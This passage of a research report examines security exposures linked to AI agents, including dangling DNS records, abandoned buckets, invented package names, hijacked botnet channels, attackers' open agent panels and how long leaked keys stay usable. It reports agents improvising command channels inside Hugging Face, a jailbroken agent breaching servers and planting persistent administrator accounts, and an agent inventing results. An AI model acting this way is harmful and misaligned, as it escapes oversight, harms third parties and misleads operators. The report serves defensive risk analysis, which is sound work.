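Portal and Burton thought that finding such names took unusual skill. Cloud providers respond to requests for missing resources in different ways, so Hazy Hawk probably checked many candidates by hand and paid for a database of past domain-name lookups. The need for skill may no longer be much of an obstacle. Silent Push had the AI model Claude Opus 5 write scripts to match domains with vulnerable providers, and reports that it had a complete takeover script within hours. However, its researchers started with the company's own database of dangling records, which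 an ordinary criminal would have to buy or build.

### Abandoned storage buckets

An old name can keep attracting visitors through a dangling record, or through programs, installation guides and web pages that still contain the addresses of files in a deleted storage bucket. An outsider who finds one of these addresses can read the bucket's name in it instead of guessing.

In November 2024, the security company watchTowr started looking for such references and registering the missing buckets under its own account. *8 Million Requests Later* describes how the company took over about 150 buckets that governments, large companies and software projects had once used. It spent a little over $400, including the logs. In two months, the buckets received more than 8 million requests from networks including those of NASA, military organisations, banks and universities.

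Many of these requests were for software updates, programs, virtual machine images or templates for setting up cloud accounts, and a criminal could have answered them with malicious versions. A page on the website of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, still linked to a 2012 software patch in one of the missing buckets. Another bucket had apparently held updates for a major company's antivirus software, and Linux machines were still requesting them. watchTowr's chief executive, Benjamin Harris, compared the experience to buying a house and getting the previous owners' letters, according to The Record's *Researchers warn of risks tied to abandoned cloud storage buckets*.

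There were fewer potential victims than the 8 million requests, because a program that checks for updates every hour makes about 1,400 requests in two months, and some of the other requests may have come from scanners. Some update tools also reject files without the right digital signature. watchTowr could have removed much of this doubt by testing what the machines would accept, but that would have meant attacking them. Amazon has since taken over the buckets so that nobody else can register them.

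watchTowr's experiment doesn't show how often criminals do this. But they clearly register abandoned buckets, since Frieß and colleagues found 5,876 hijacks on Amazon's storage service, and Hazy Hawk took over a bucket called oercommons in March 2025.

### Whether agents leave more names behind

No one appears to have measured how many dangling records agents create. The hijacking study ended in 2023, before coding agents were common, and Silent Push doesn't say who or what created the records in its sample.

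Preview sites are the most obvious concern, because an agent can create one in minutes and nobody expects it to last. The closest evidence comes from hosting companies that developers use for small apps and tests. Frieß and colleagues found 14 hijacked names on Netlify and 50 on Pantheon, where site names can start with "test-" or "dev-". They don't report how many names they monitored on either service, so the low counts could mean that hijacks there were rare or that they monitored few names.

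Most quick previews probably don't leave a dangling record. Netlify gives a new site an address such as my-demo.netlify.app, which works without any change to the developer's domain. To also create demo.example.com, the agent needs access to the company's DNS settings, which many developers wouldn't give it. If someone deletes the preview, an outsider may be able to claim my-demo.netlify.app and receive visitors from old links, but wouldn't get example.com's cookies or reputation.

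An agent that deletes cloud resources may be a bigger risk than one that creates previews. Squarcina and colleagues blame dangling records partly on poor communication between the person who releases a resource and the person who manages the domain. An agent with access to the cloud account but not the domain-name settings is in the same position as the person who releases the resource. It can delete an app that seems unused, but it can't remove the domain record that points to the app and may not know the record exists.

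Agents could also reduce the problem. Before deleting an app, an agent with access to both systems can check every record that points to it, a tedious job that people often skip. The scripts that Silent Push used to find targets would work just as well for owners checking their own domains. Agents may well leave fewer dangling records per deleted app than people do but more in total, because they create and delete so many apps.

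### Package names that models invent

Researchers have studied invented package names much more closely. The risk depends on how often models invent names and how often outsiders register them.

In April 2026, for *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models nearly 40,000 programming questions each and checked the packages they mentioned against the public registries for Python and JavaScript. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of packages that didn't exist. That is little better than the 5.2% average that Spracklen and colleagues found for commercial models in 2024. The one open model tested, DeepSeek V3.2, was at 4.8%, so it did not show the wide gap that had separated open models from commercial ones.

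Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of up to 6.1%. Those rates counted some correct code as errors, because a Python package can have one name in the registry and another in the code that uses it. Other studies that extract names from code may contain the same mistake.

Small models that run on a developer's own computer seem to do worse. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) examined 823 package names from such models and flagged 179 as suspicious. About half of those, or roughly 11% of the total, didn't exist. The other half existed but looked dubious. One was "skimage", a plausible but wrong name for the popular package scikit-image. A developer who installs skimage gets whatever its owner has published.

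To find out how often outsiders register the invented names, Churilov checked the registries again in November. Of 2,282 invented names, somebody had registered 25 within about six months:

25 ÷ 2,282 ≈ 1.1%

One of these packages contained malware. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Some could be harmless, because researchers also register such names to keep them away from criminals.

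Churilov also accidentally tested whether publishing invented names attracts attackers, because a list of 104 names that all five models had invented was public for six months. Somebody registered 1 of these names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% in both cases. The test could only have detected an increase of roughly tenfold or more, and few people seem to have downloaded the list. More worryingly, the models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

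These rates may not apply to today's agents. All five models have newer successors, and Churilov only asked them to write code. An agent can search the registry before it installs anything, which might catch most invented names. But *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes coding agents that act directly on invented names of code repositories and add-on skills, and an outsider could register those names. None of these studies documents a real attack on an agent's user through an invented name.

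### Web addresses that models invent

Models also make up web addresses. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) explains that generated code may load files from a domain or a GitHub account that doesn't exist. An outsider who registers that domain or account can then control what the code loads.

The security company Netcraft asked a model simple questions about where to log in to 50 brands' sites. Apostol's *Vulnerable AI Delivers Phishing Links for Query Prompts* reports that 34% of the 131 addresses the model suggested were wrong. Most of the wrong ones were unregistered, unused or inactive, so an outsider could have taken over many of them.

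In June 2026, Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting* described a much larger test, in which researchers sent 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small models from 2025. They designed the prompts to exploit the models' known weaknesses, so the results don't show how often an ordinary user would get a false address. The models produced 2.1 million addresses, of which 37% led nowhere. Unit 42 says these included about 250,000 unregistered domains that an attacker could buy. But it also says that only about 87,630 of the addresses had an unregistered main domain. Each address has only one main domain, so the two figures can't both be right, and the lower one is the safer upper limit on how many domains an attacker could buy.

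Unit 42 then watched for new registrations. It describes five cases in which someone registered a predicted domain for criminal use 23 to 51 days after the models had invented it. One of these domains hosted a fake version of a postal service's online marketplace, which collected visitors' payment details. The attacker had built the site with an AI coding assistant.

The article doesn't show that the attackers got any of the names from a model, or that a model sent anyone to the fake sites. Unit 42 treats these cases as evidence that attackers are exploiting the models' mistakes, but a simpler explanation is that criminals and language models both combine a brand with an obvious word such as "login" or "business". In a sixth case, a criminal had registered the domain 11 months before the models suggested it, so the criminal can't have got it from the models' answers in this test. Five matches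 are also few for a watchlist with tens of thousands of names.

People make plenty of these mistakes too. IBM's *Spooky action* describes research that found web links to more than 572,000 domains that don't exist, many of them typing errors or leftover placeholders. Agents would have to invent a lot of domains to add much to that total. But a person who clicks on a dead link usually gives up, while a program with an invented address in its code may keep requesting it for years, as the machines that contacted watchTowr's buckets did.

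## Takeovers of botnets, backdoors and other remote-control channels

Some programs contact an old name to get orders rather than files, and whoever responds at that name can tell them what to do. A command channel is the route by which a remote operator sends orders to software on other machines and gets the results back. Criminals use command channels to run botnets, which are networks of infected machines, and companies use them to manage servers and laptops. AI agents can also improvise them, as OpenAI's agents did when they used a public dataset to post commands for machines inside Hugging Face.

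The controlled machine usually starts the exchange. Every few minutes it contacts a server, web page or chat account, collects any new orders and carries them out. Firewalls tend to allow this, as they do tunnels. The machine's safety depends on how it checks where an order came from. If it accepts any answer from the right domain name, the owner of that name controls it. If it reads orders from a shared file, anyone who can edit the file controls it. An outsider who takes over the channel controls every machine that listens to it, without breaking into any of them. Even an outsider who can only read the channel may learn a lot, because the results that machines send back often contain passwords.

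### How a channel changes hands

These takeovers usually result from ordinary mistakes, such as forgetting to renew a domain, choosing one that outsiders can predict, or putting a control page online without a login. Operators also reuse passwords. The criminals behind the Emotet botnet stored their malware on hacked websites and used the same password for their backdoors on all of them. In July 2020, an unknown person got into many of these sites and replaced the malware with animated pictures.

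Some attackers send their orders through a chat service instead of running a server. The malware in Darktrace's *Qubitstrike* (2023) uses Discord. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes a botnet that is built around an AI agent, spreads through exposed Docker interfaces and uses Telegram. An outsider can't easily impersonate Telegram, but a program needs an access token to use a Telegram bot, and anyone who finds the token can act as that bot.

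Operators can prevent most takeovers by signing their orders with a secret key, so that each machine can check who sent them. The controllers of Conficker, a computer worm that infected millions of machines starting in 2008, signed their orders this way. Researchers who registered Conficker's domains could count the infected machines but couldn't give them valid orders.

### The Torpig takeover

Torpig, a botnet that stole bank logins and card numbers, had no such protection for its messages. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, controlled it for ten days, as they describe in *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (2009).

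Torpig reached its victims' computers through hacked websites. Another malicious program, Mebroot, installed it and could replace it with a newer version. Torpig then collected what people typed into their browsers and the passwords saved in their email programs, and sent this data to its command server every 20 minutes.

A registrar or the police can shut down a botnet that relies on a single domain, so each infected machine used the current date to calculate which domains to contact. It first tried a name that changed every week, with .com, then .net, then .biz. If none of these gave a valid response, it tried a name that changed every day, and finally a few fixed ones. All the machines did the same calculation, so anyone who had reverse-engineered the program could predict which domains they would try in the coming weeks.

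The criminals usually registered the weekly .com name, and sometimes the .net name as a backup, but not far in advance. The researchers registered the .com and .net names for the three weeks starting 25 January 2009. At the prices of the time, the six names would have cost $30 to $60. The criminals already held the .biz names, but the machines tried those only if the .com and .net names had failed.

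An infected machine also moved on to the next domain name if the server didn't answer in the expected form. Torpig scrambled its messages with a simple method that other researchers had broken in late 2008, and the machines had no way to verify who had sent a reply. The team's server replied with only an acknowledgement, which was enough to keep the machines contacting it.

The server went online early, on 19 January, and 359 machines contacted it at once, probably because their clocks were wrong. The researchers had rented space from two hosting companies known for ignoring complaints, and had used two registrars in case one cut them off. On 31 January, one registrar suspended the .com name after an abuse complaint, and the machines switched to the .net name. On 4 February, the criminals used Mebroot to send out a new version of Torpig that calculated different names, and the researchers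 lost control of the botnet with more than a week of their registrations left. They don't know why the criminals took so long.

In those ten days, 1,247,642 internet addresses contacted the server. This greatly overstates the number of victims, because many internet providers often give their customers new addresses, and one machine used 694 of them. Torpig's messages included an identifier based on the machine's hard disk. Using this and a few other details, the researchers counted 182,914 machines. They removed 40 that looked like other researchers' test machines and 74 that had sent requests Torpig would never send, which left 182,800:

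1,247,642 ÷ 182,800 ≈ 6.8 addresses per machine

About 49,000 machines were online at any one time. More than three-quarters of all the machines in the botnet made contact within the first 48 hours, so even a two-day takeover would have reached most of them.

The machines sent almost 70 GB of data, including these items:

| Type of data | Items received |
|---|---|
| Contents of web forms | 11,966,532 |
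| Email addresses | 1,258,862 |
| Windows passwords and uncategorised data | 1,235,122 |
| Logins for receiving email | 415,206 |
| Saved website logins | 411,039 |
| Logins for sending email | 100,472 |
| Email account settings | 54,090 |
| File-transfer logins | 12,307 |

The researchers extracted 1,660 card numbers from this data, along with logins for 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions, including 1,770 PayPal accounts. Thirty of the card numbers came from one victim, who worked from home for a call centre and typed in customers' orders. At published black-market prices, the accounts and cards were worth between $83,000 and $8.3 million.

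The researchers passed information to internet providers and the FBI. They never sent the machines new settings, because an unexpected change might have harmed a computer somewhere such as a hospital. A criminal with the same six domain names could have sent settings that showed victims fake bank pages.

Torpig also opened two ports on every infected machine so that traffic could pass through the machine. About 20% of the machines, or roughly 37,000, were reachable from the internet. Stone-Gross and colleagues checked the 10,000 most active addresses against a list of known spam sources. They found 244 on the list, flagged for spam-related malware or for passing on spammers' traffic through open proxies, but couldn't tell whether Torpig was the reason.

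### Backdoors with expired domains

Outsiders can also take over smaller channels years after their creators have lost interest in them. watchTowr's *Backdooring Your Backdoors* (January 2025) describes how the company took over domains used by web shells. A web shell is a page that an intruder leaves on a hacked website to run commands there later. Many intruders download a ready-made shell, and some developers of these shells have hidden a way in for themselves. The shell might accept a hidden master login, or it might load an invisible image from the developer's domain, which tells the developer where the shell is installed.

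watchTowr collected as many web shells as it could, extracted the domains they contacted and registered more than 40 that nobody owned any longer, for about $20 each. Its server recorded the incoming requests and replied with an error. By the time of publication, the company had identified over 4,000 hacked systems, including one at the Federal High Court of Nigeria and others belonging to the governments of China and Bangladesh. The company had earlier bought the former domain of a directory server for .mobi names, also for $20, and found more than 135,000 systems still contacting it, according to The Hacker News (2025).

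watchTowr probably couldn't have commanded all 4,000 of the hacked systems. More than 3,900 of them were websites that it identified through a single type of backdoor, which gives itself away by loading an image. The image request usually reveals only the website's domain, because current browsers leave out the rest of the address. A hijacker would still have to find the shell on the site and might need its password. Other shells were more generous and sent their full address and password to watchTowr's server.

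The hidden logins show that some criminals planned to take over other criminals' victims, but watchTowr's logs can't show how often they did. The company gave the domains to the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that prevents criminals from taking control of such domains.

Police have used the same approach against much larger networks. In August 2023, the FBI redirected the Qakbot botnet's traffic to its own servers and instructed the infected machines to download a program that removed the malware. It had identified more than 700,000 infected machines. Takeovers by researchers and police show that a channel was open to anyone with the skill to use it. They can't show how often criminals take over such channels, because researchers pick weak channels and publish their results, while criminals normally keep their takeovers secret.

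### When spies and criminals take over

The best-documented hostile takeovers are the work of Turla, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russia's security service. In October 2019, British and American intelligence agencies reported that Turla had broken into the command servers of Iranian hackers and used them to install its own tools on the Iranians' victims. Turla had also scanned for Iranian backdoors and tried to use the ones it found.

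In January 2023, the security company Mandiant described a suspected Turla operation that, like watchTowr's experiment, started with expired domains. The domains had belonged to Andromeda, a common type of malware from the early 2010s that spread on USB sticks. In 2022, the operators re-registered at least three of them, studied the infected machines that still contacted them, and used the old infections to install spying tools on a few selected machines in Ukraine.

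Microsoft and the network company Lumen reported another case in December 2024, in which Turla used the command servers of a group based in Pakistan to reach targets in Afghanistan. Turla had used the tools or infrastructure of at least six other groups in seven years, according to Microsoft. Turla is unusually skilled, so its habits are weak evidence of what ordinary criminals do, but they show that an outsider may want a channel for reasons other than money.

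Ordinary criminals more often remove a rival's malware than take it over. Unit 42 and Spahn et al. both saw intruders delete rivals' programs from the researchers' decoys. In 2019, the security company Intezer described two cryptocurrency-mining gangs, Pacha and Rocke, competing for the same cloud servers. Pacha's malware stopped Rocke's miner and blocked its connections.

These evictions are common, but most probably don't involve taking over a command channel. The new intruder can get in through the same weak password or unpatched flaw as the previous one, then remove whatever is already there. Evictions are therefore good evidence that several outsiders find the same open service, but weak evidence that anyone looks for channels left by earlier intruders.

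### Attackers who leave their own agents open

Criminals who use AI agents have left many of their own control pages and files open to the internet. The most striking cases in 2026 involve Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents working on a problem. A user gives it a starting point, such as a website, and a goal, such as finding a way into it. The agents write what they discover on a shared board, read each other's findings and decide what to try next. A person can also add hints to the board.

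The Cairn control panel ships without a login, according to slabb (2026), who read its source code and then ran a copy (*The control panel behind a 100-site AI hacking spree has no login*). *Inside Cairn* (Snorre Fagerland, 2026) reports that a researcher at the security company NorForge searched Shodan and Censys for open panels and found more than 20 that attackers were probably using. Fourteen belonged to one Chinese-speaking group and contained over 1,100 attack projects, mostly against organisations in the United States, Japan and Australia. The panels showed the targets' names and weaknesses, along with passwords and access keys. One gave root access to the server where the attackers collected stolen data.

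*How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Fagerland started finding the panels around 2 October and watched one hacker break into the websites of more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. Reuters also read the hacker's panel to identify the victims, so at least two outside parties had access to it. Either could presumably have influenced the hacker's agents too, since a hint on the board reaches every agent on the project. There seems to be no public report of a rival criminal doing this.

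A criminal who took over such a panel could inherit a good deal of access. Zorz (2026) reports in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* that attackers using Cairn got access or data at 10 of at least 19 organisations they targeted. Fagerland also found open panels that seemed to belong to legitimate security testers, which may have made public the weaknesses that clients had paid the testers to find.

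Google's threat intelligence team found another attacker's tool on an exposed staging server, a machine where attackers keep files for later use. The tool, exploit_agent, uses several language models to write and run attacks on software flaws, according to Application Security Standards' *Google Finds AI Exploit Framework, Urges Faster Security Response*. Google says attackers have used such a framework in real attacks, as Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*.

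Other finds suggest that this carelessness is widespread. The security company CloudSEK studied an attacker who sent orders to a group of AI agents over Telegram. Anyone could access the whole home directory of the attacker's server through the same Python web server as in the opening example, on port 18080. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in October the security company SOCRadar found seven open servers linked to two ransomware groups. The servers held AI chats, stolen credentials and 46 versions of the groups' encryption programs. *Hackers Used AI Assistant Cursor for Attacks on Corporate Networks* describes 28 publicly accessible chat sessions between an extortion group and its coding agent.

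### BabidiGhost's two servers

SOCRadar reconstructed one of these operations in unusual detail in November. The operator, whom it calls BabidiGhost, was a French speaker with limited skills who used an agent modified to ignore its safety training. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026) summarises SOCRadar's first report. Over nine days, the operator typed 1,801 plain-language orders, and the agent attacked more than 50 targets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. Of the 14 that SOCRadar examined closely, the agent fully breached two and partly breached three.

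The operator sent the AI agent its orders from a small French business's server, which had been hijacked and left open by the operator. According to Faisal (2026), in *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks*, anyone could have copied files from the server, including every order, about 10 GB of stolen data and the access token for a Telegram bot. The agent sent stolen files out through a Telegram bot, so another criminal with a working token might have been able to intercept some of them. SOCRadar didn't use any of the credentials it found, so it couldn't show how much control they gave.

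The operation seemed to end on 14 November, when the AI provider cancelled the agent's key. In fact, it continued elsewhere. SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) covers a second server, where the agent itself had run, and reports that the agent took over 1,093 servers running Metabase, a tool for viewing company databases, in four weeks. It had tried 19,979, according to ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers* (2026):

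1,093 ÷ 19,979 ≈ 5.5%

The recorded bill for the AI model was about $27. SOCRadar counted only takeovers it had evidence for, because the agent had invented results at least once. After taking over a Metabase server, the agent created extra administrator accounts so that the operator could return even if the owner changed the password. Those accounts could easily outlast the campaign, and anyone who obtained their passwords could use them.

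The second server also belonged to somebody else. The operator had broken in on 16 October through an exposed Redis database and added SSH keys to keep access, then used the server as a base for attacking thousands of other organisations. It is unclear who or what had left Redis exposed.

### How well the comparison fits agents

In most of these cases, a person set up the agent's control page or server and left it open, so the cases resemble the exposed OpenClaw gateways more than a channel that an agent creates partway through a task. Torpig and the web shells illustrate how a channel can fail, but they are poor evidence of how likely someone is to notice.

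An agent's improvised channel could well be as weakly protected as Torpig's. An agent that needs to pass commands between two machines will probably use whatever is available, such as a public repository or a tunnel, and has little reason to add signatures to a channel it needs for only an hour. This isn't certain, since OpenAI's agents encrypted some of the files they stored in public.

It would be much harder to find, however. Criminals had put Torpig on 182,800 machines, and anyone could download a web shell, so researchers could study the code and learn which domains to register. An agent's script may exist on only one or two machines, and an outsider who comes across its messages would have to guess what they do. Cairn panels are easier to find with a search engine because every copy looks alike.

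An improvised channel is also harder to take over if it is short-lived. The researchers who took over Torpig knew its domain names weeks in advance, and outsiders had years to take over the old Andromeda infections. If an agent uses a channel for an hour and then closes it, an outsider has almost no chance to take it over. But if the agent closes only its own end and leaves a program running on the other machine, that program may keep checking for commands for months, making the channel more like an abandoned backdoor.

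The reward is usually smaller too. Few criminals would spend days working out a private message format to control one developer's test server when they can scan for thousands of databases with weak passwords, though a spy might if the server belonged to a company they were targeting.

Agents could become easier targets if copies of one model choose similar repository names, ports and message formats when they face the same problem. An outsider could then ask that model to solve the problem, note its choices and search for them on other systems. Nobody seems to have measured how similar these choices are, but researchers could do so cheaply by giving a few hundred agents the same task.

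Researchers could test whether outsiders already look for such channels by letting agents build them on isolated machines, leaving the channels running and recording every visitor. Visits alone would be weak evidence, because scanners routinely contact machines across the internet, and curious people and other researchers may visit too, as they did with the Torpig server. A correctly formatted command from a visitor would be much stronger evidence, especially if the format existed only in that agent's code.

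Attackers' tools could also provide evidence. Some scanners already request the files where Claude and OpenClaw may keep their keys. If a captured scanner also looked for the scripts or message boards that agents tend to leave behind, that would show that someone wanted to find them, just as Turla scanned for Iranian backdoors. GitHub, Hugging Face and the tunnel companies may already have useful records, because they can see when an unrelated account reads or changes something that an agent created.

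## How long exposures last and the resulting chance of compromise

Leaked keys often work for years, while open servers tend to disappear within days or weeks. Nobody seems to have measured how long exposures created by AI agents last, so this evidence comes from exposures of all origins.

### Leaked keys

GitGuardian re-tests old leaked secrets every year. Of those that worked when it found them in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and 64% in January 2026. The share is higher for newer leaks. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), a summary page, gives 66% for 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025.

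Most revocation seems to happen soon after exposure. About 23% of the 2025 secrets had already stopped working, although some had been public for only a short time. Of the 2022 secrets that still worked in January 2025, only about 8% stopped working in the following year.

Leon found a similar pattern in *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, after checking 10,000 working secrets from public GitHub repositories every day for 31 days in autumn 2023. At the end, 74% still worked, though a 31-day study can't support the "never" in the title. Owners who revoked a key were most likely to do so in the first three days. GitGuardian's own figures, reported in TechRadar's *Millions of secrets and auth keys were leaked on GitHub last year*, suggest that owners were slower to begin revoking secrets. They revoked 2.6% within an hour, and 91.6% still worked after five days.

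Reporting a leaked secret often doesn't get it revoked. Truffle Security reported 22,000 working secrets on GitLab and Bitbucket to users and to the companies that had issued them, and 80.9% still worked six months later.

Most leaked AWS keys still work, and one reason may be that many of them probably open nothing anyone cares about. In Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026), the median live key was five years old, and the median account whose bill Truffle Security could read had spent three cents in July. An owner who has forgotten an old experiment has no reason to revoke its key. But 768 of the keys gave full control of a company's account, and a thief can run up a large bill even on an abandoned account.

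Keys on live websites also stay public for a long time. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) examined 10 million websites and found 1,748 working keys, which had been public for 12 months on average. Only about 10% disappeared in the first month. Of the keys in JavaScript files, 62% were in bundles, the combined files that a build tool produces when a developer publishes a site. An agent could therefore check its source code for keys and still leak one when it builds and publishes the site.

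### How quickly issuers cut off a key

AWS usually quarantines leaked keys instead of disabling them, to avoid disrupting customers' live systems. Datadog Security Labs' *Known compromised IAM user access key* warns that an intruder can still do many dangerous things with a quarantined key if the key's permissions allow them.

Leaked AWS keys can stay in quarantine for years. Truffle Security found that 929 of the leaked keys that still worked were quarantined, 112 of them under a version of the quarantine that AWS stopped applying in 2023. AWS had notified the owners, who had apparently done nothing.

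GitHub's practice of reporting leaked keys to their issuers seems to help get them revoked. Truffle Security found that owners or issuers were about four times as likely to revoke AWS keys leaked on GitHub as those leaked on GitLab or Bitbucket. The sites' users may also differ, so the reporting may not explain the whole gap.

Even a deleted key can keep working for several minutes. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026) deleted a key and kept sending requests with it until they all failed. Over ten trials, the key took a median of about 16 minutes to stop working, and at most 23. A newer type of key for Google's Gemini models stopped working after about a minute, and keys for Google service accounts after about five seconds. Google first declined to fix the delay, then reopened the report as a top-priority bug in May 2026.

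### Open services

The best data on open services come from *Ollama in the Wild*, which scanned the internet daily for a year for Ollama, a program for running language models. The median address was open on 5 days. About 26% appeared on only one day, and 10% on at least 90.

The average is much higher than the median:

4.8 million daily sightings ÷ 152,137 addresses ≈ 32 days

The long-lived tenth must account for at least two-fifths of all exposure time. Addresses seen on only one day were often at the largest cloud companies, while those seen for more than six months were more often at smaller server-rental companies. This may be because people are more likely to forget a server that costs a few dollars a month.

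These figures could understate how long a server stays open, because a server that changes its address counts as two shorter exposures. About 775 addresses appeared each day, which would add up to some 280,000 in a year, but the data contain only 152,137 different addresses. Roughly half of the arrivals must therefore have been addresses that had disappeared and returned, though some of these may only have seemed to disappear because a scan missed them.

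Tool servers for agents may be the closest comparison for services that agents create, since many are quick experiments. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, confirmed 464 of them on the public internet on 21 July 2026. Three days later, 193 (41.6%) were gone. Padilla attributes this to preview sites, automated tests and laptops that go offline. If servers disappeared at a constant rate, they would last a little under six more days on average.

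Servers with critical flaws lasted longer. Only 9 of the 41 (22%) disappeared in those three days, perhaps because people were using them for real work. But the total number of servers found had more than tripled in the three days before, so changes in what the scanner could find probably explain part of both the increase and the later disappearances.

### From duration to a chance of compromise

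Suppose that attackers break into a certain kind of service at a constant average rate, so that each minute is as dangerous as the one before. If the mean time to the first compromise is m, a service survives each minute with a probability of about 1 − 1/m. Multiplying these probabilities over a period t gives a survival chance of about e^(−t/m), where e is roughly 2.718. The chance of compromise is the rest:

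P(compromise within t) = 1 − e^(−t/m)

On Unit 42's decoys with weak passwords, the mean for SSH was 184 minutes. For an SSH server open for half an hour, the formula gives

1 − e^(−30/184) ≈ 15%

The table applies it to all four services in that experiment.

| Service | Mean delay in minutes | Open for 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 8 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH | 184 | 5% | 15% | 93% | Over 99% |
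| Postgres | 511 | 2% | 6% | 61% | 94% |
| Remote desktop | 667 | 1% | 4% | 51% | 88% |
| Samba | 2,485 | 0.4% | 1% | 18% | 44% |

The same experiment used an equal number of decoys for each service, so the predicted share compromised after 24 hours is the average of the last column, about 82%, compared with the 80% Unit 42 observed.

That is close, but the test is weak because a different assumption also gives a result near 80%. If attackers had compromised every decoy at exactly its service's mean time, then after 24 hours they would have had all the SSH, Postgres and remote desktop decoys and none of the Samba ones, or 75% in total. The check supports the formula for exposures of about a day, but provides little evidence about the first half hour, which matters most for a temporary preview.

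The typical Ollama server stays exposed for about five days. A service with a weak password that stays open that long has a 94% chance of compromise, even at the slow rate of compromise seen for Samba.

### Where the formula fails

Attack rates aren't constant. On the SSH decoys, later break-ins came about 55 minutes apart, while the first took much longer. With a mean of 55 minutes, the chance of compromise during a half-hour exposure rises from 15% to 42%. The higher figure may suit a rented server whose address is already on target lists. For an address nobody has noticed yet, the formula may overstate the risk in the first few minutes, because a scanner has to find the service before anyone can attack it.

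Attacks also come in bursts, like the one that compromised nearly all the Postgres decoys at once. If a company's agents leave ten similar databases open, the company could easily lose all of them or none, so it can't treat them as ten independent risks.

Exposures of the same kind can also differ too much for one average rate to describe them all. Suppose half of a company's forgotten databases have guessable passwords and the other half have long random ones. With Postgres's mean delay, attackers would compromise about 47% of all the databases within a day but only 50% within a month, because they would never get into the ones with random passwords.

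A strong token can bring the chance of compromise close to zero as long as the software has no flaw that bypasses it. But not every token is strong. The fixed tokens that Padilla reported to software maintainers were often predictable or even empty.

### An estimate for a month of agent work

The expected number of compromises is

number of tasks × share of tasks that create an exposure × chance of compromise in time

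Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a month on cloud servers, and some leave a Postgres database open to the internet. The chance of compromise depends on how many of these databases have a guessable password and how long they stay open. Unit 42 measured the mean delay before compromise, 511 minutes, in 2021, and all the other inputs are assumptions.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
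|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per month (assumed) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that leave a database open (assumed) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Share of those with a guessable password (assumed) | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Time open (assumed) | 30 minutes | 8 hours | 7 days |
| Chance of compromise in that time, given a guessable password (calculated) | 5.7% | 61% | Nearly 100% |
| Expected compromises per month | 0.0006 | 0.6 | 50 |

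In the middle case, the calculation is

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.61 ≈ 0.6

or about seven compromises a year. The low case gives one in roughly 150 years, and the high case gives more than one a day. A range that wide can't tell the company how worried to be.

Measuring the share of tasks that leave a database open would improve the estimate most. Moving that share from its lowest to its highest value changes the estimate a hundredfold, while the password assumption changes it fiftyfold and the time open changes it less than twentyfold. The share of tasks also has the least evidence behind it.

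### Closing things automatically

The estimate is more useful for comparing remedies, because each remedy changes a particular factor. In the middle case, closing every database after 30 minutes instead of 8 hours cuts the expected number of compromises from 0.6 to about 0.06 a month. Giving every database a long random password would reduce the number further without interrupting anyone's work.

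A time limit prevents most break-ins only if it is shorter than the usual delay before an attack. Cutting an exposure from a month to a week barely changes the chance of compromise, because attackers will probably have got in within the first week. In the Ollama data, a limit of seven days per address would have removed more than three-quarters of the exposure time, but probably a much smaller share of the break-ins.

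There seems to be no published trial of automatic expiry for services that agents create. Expiry would also close services people still want, such as a preview that a client plans to open the next morning. The person who asked for the preview could extend the time limit, but if the agent can extend it too, a forgotten service may stay open anyway. A watchdog like the one Elastic found would defeat a limit that only stopped the running program.

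### Blocking incoming connections by default

A default block stops most open services from becoming exposures. If it prevented 90% of exposures, the middle estimate would fall to a tenth, the same reduction as with the 30-minute limit.

Ollama shows why a secure default has to cover every way of installing a program. According to *Ollama in the Wild*, an ordinary installation accepts connections only from the same machine, but many tutorials tell users to change this setting, and the official Docker image listens on all interfaces. The scans don't show how many servers became public in each of these ways.

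Relying on owners to fix problems later seems to work badly. The researchers found that, for each of five security updates, at most 2.9% of the addresses running an older version had installed the update by the end of the study. Hosting companies could do more, since the ten largest in the data accounted for 47% of the exposure time. They could warn customers whose Ollama port is public, or block the port unless the customer asks to open it.

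Blocking incoming connections causes problems when an agent needs to show someone a page or receive messages from an outside service. It also doesn't stop tunnels, which start with an outgoing connection. An agent that can't open a port may well open a tunnel instead, so a company that blocks ports should also give its agents an approved way to share a page behind a login.

### Credentials that last minutes

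Short-lived credentials protect best where attackers are slow to use what they find. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports that in the Cybenari experiment, a key exposed on GitHub was first used after about two minutes, while one on a web server was first used after 47 hours. A 15-minute expiry would have prevented the use of the web server key but not the GitHub key.

Expiry also fails if a thief can use a stolen key to create another. Leon cites earlier research in which deleted AWS keys still worked for four seconds, long enough to create new credentials. A short-lived key therefore shouldn't have permission to create long-lived ones. Google's slow deletion causes a related problem for any company that creates a key for a single task and deletes it afterwards, because the key may still work 23 minutes after the task ends.

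*Agent Authenticator* proposes giving an agent in the cloud credentials for one task and storing the keys in secure hardware, where neither the agent nor a thief could copy them. A person would set an expiry date and approve risky actions. The design hasn't been fully built, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works or how often the approvals would interrupt people.

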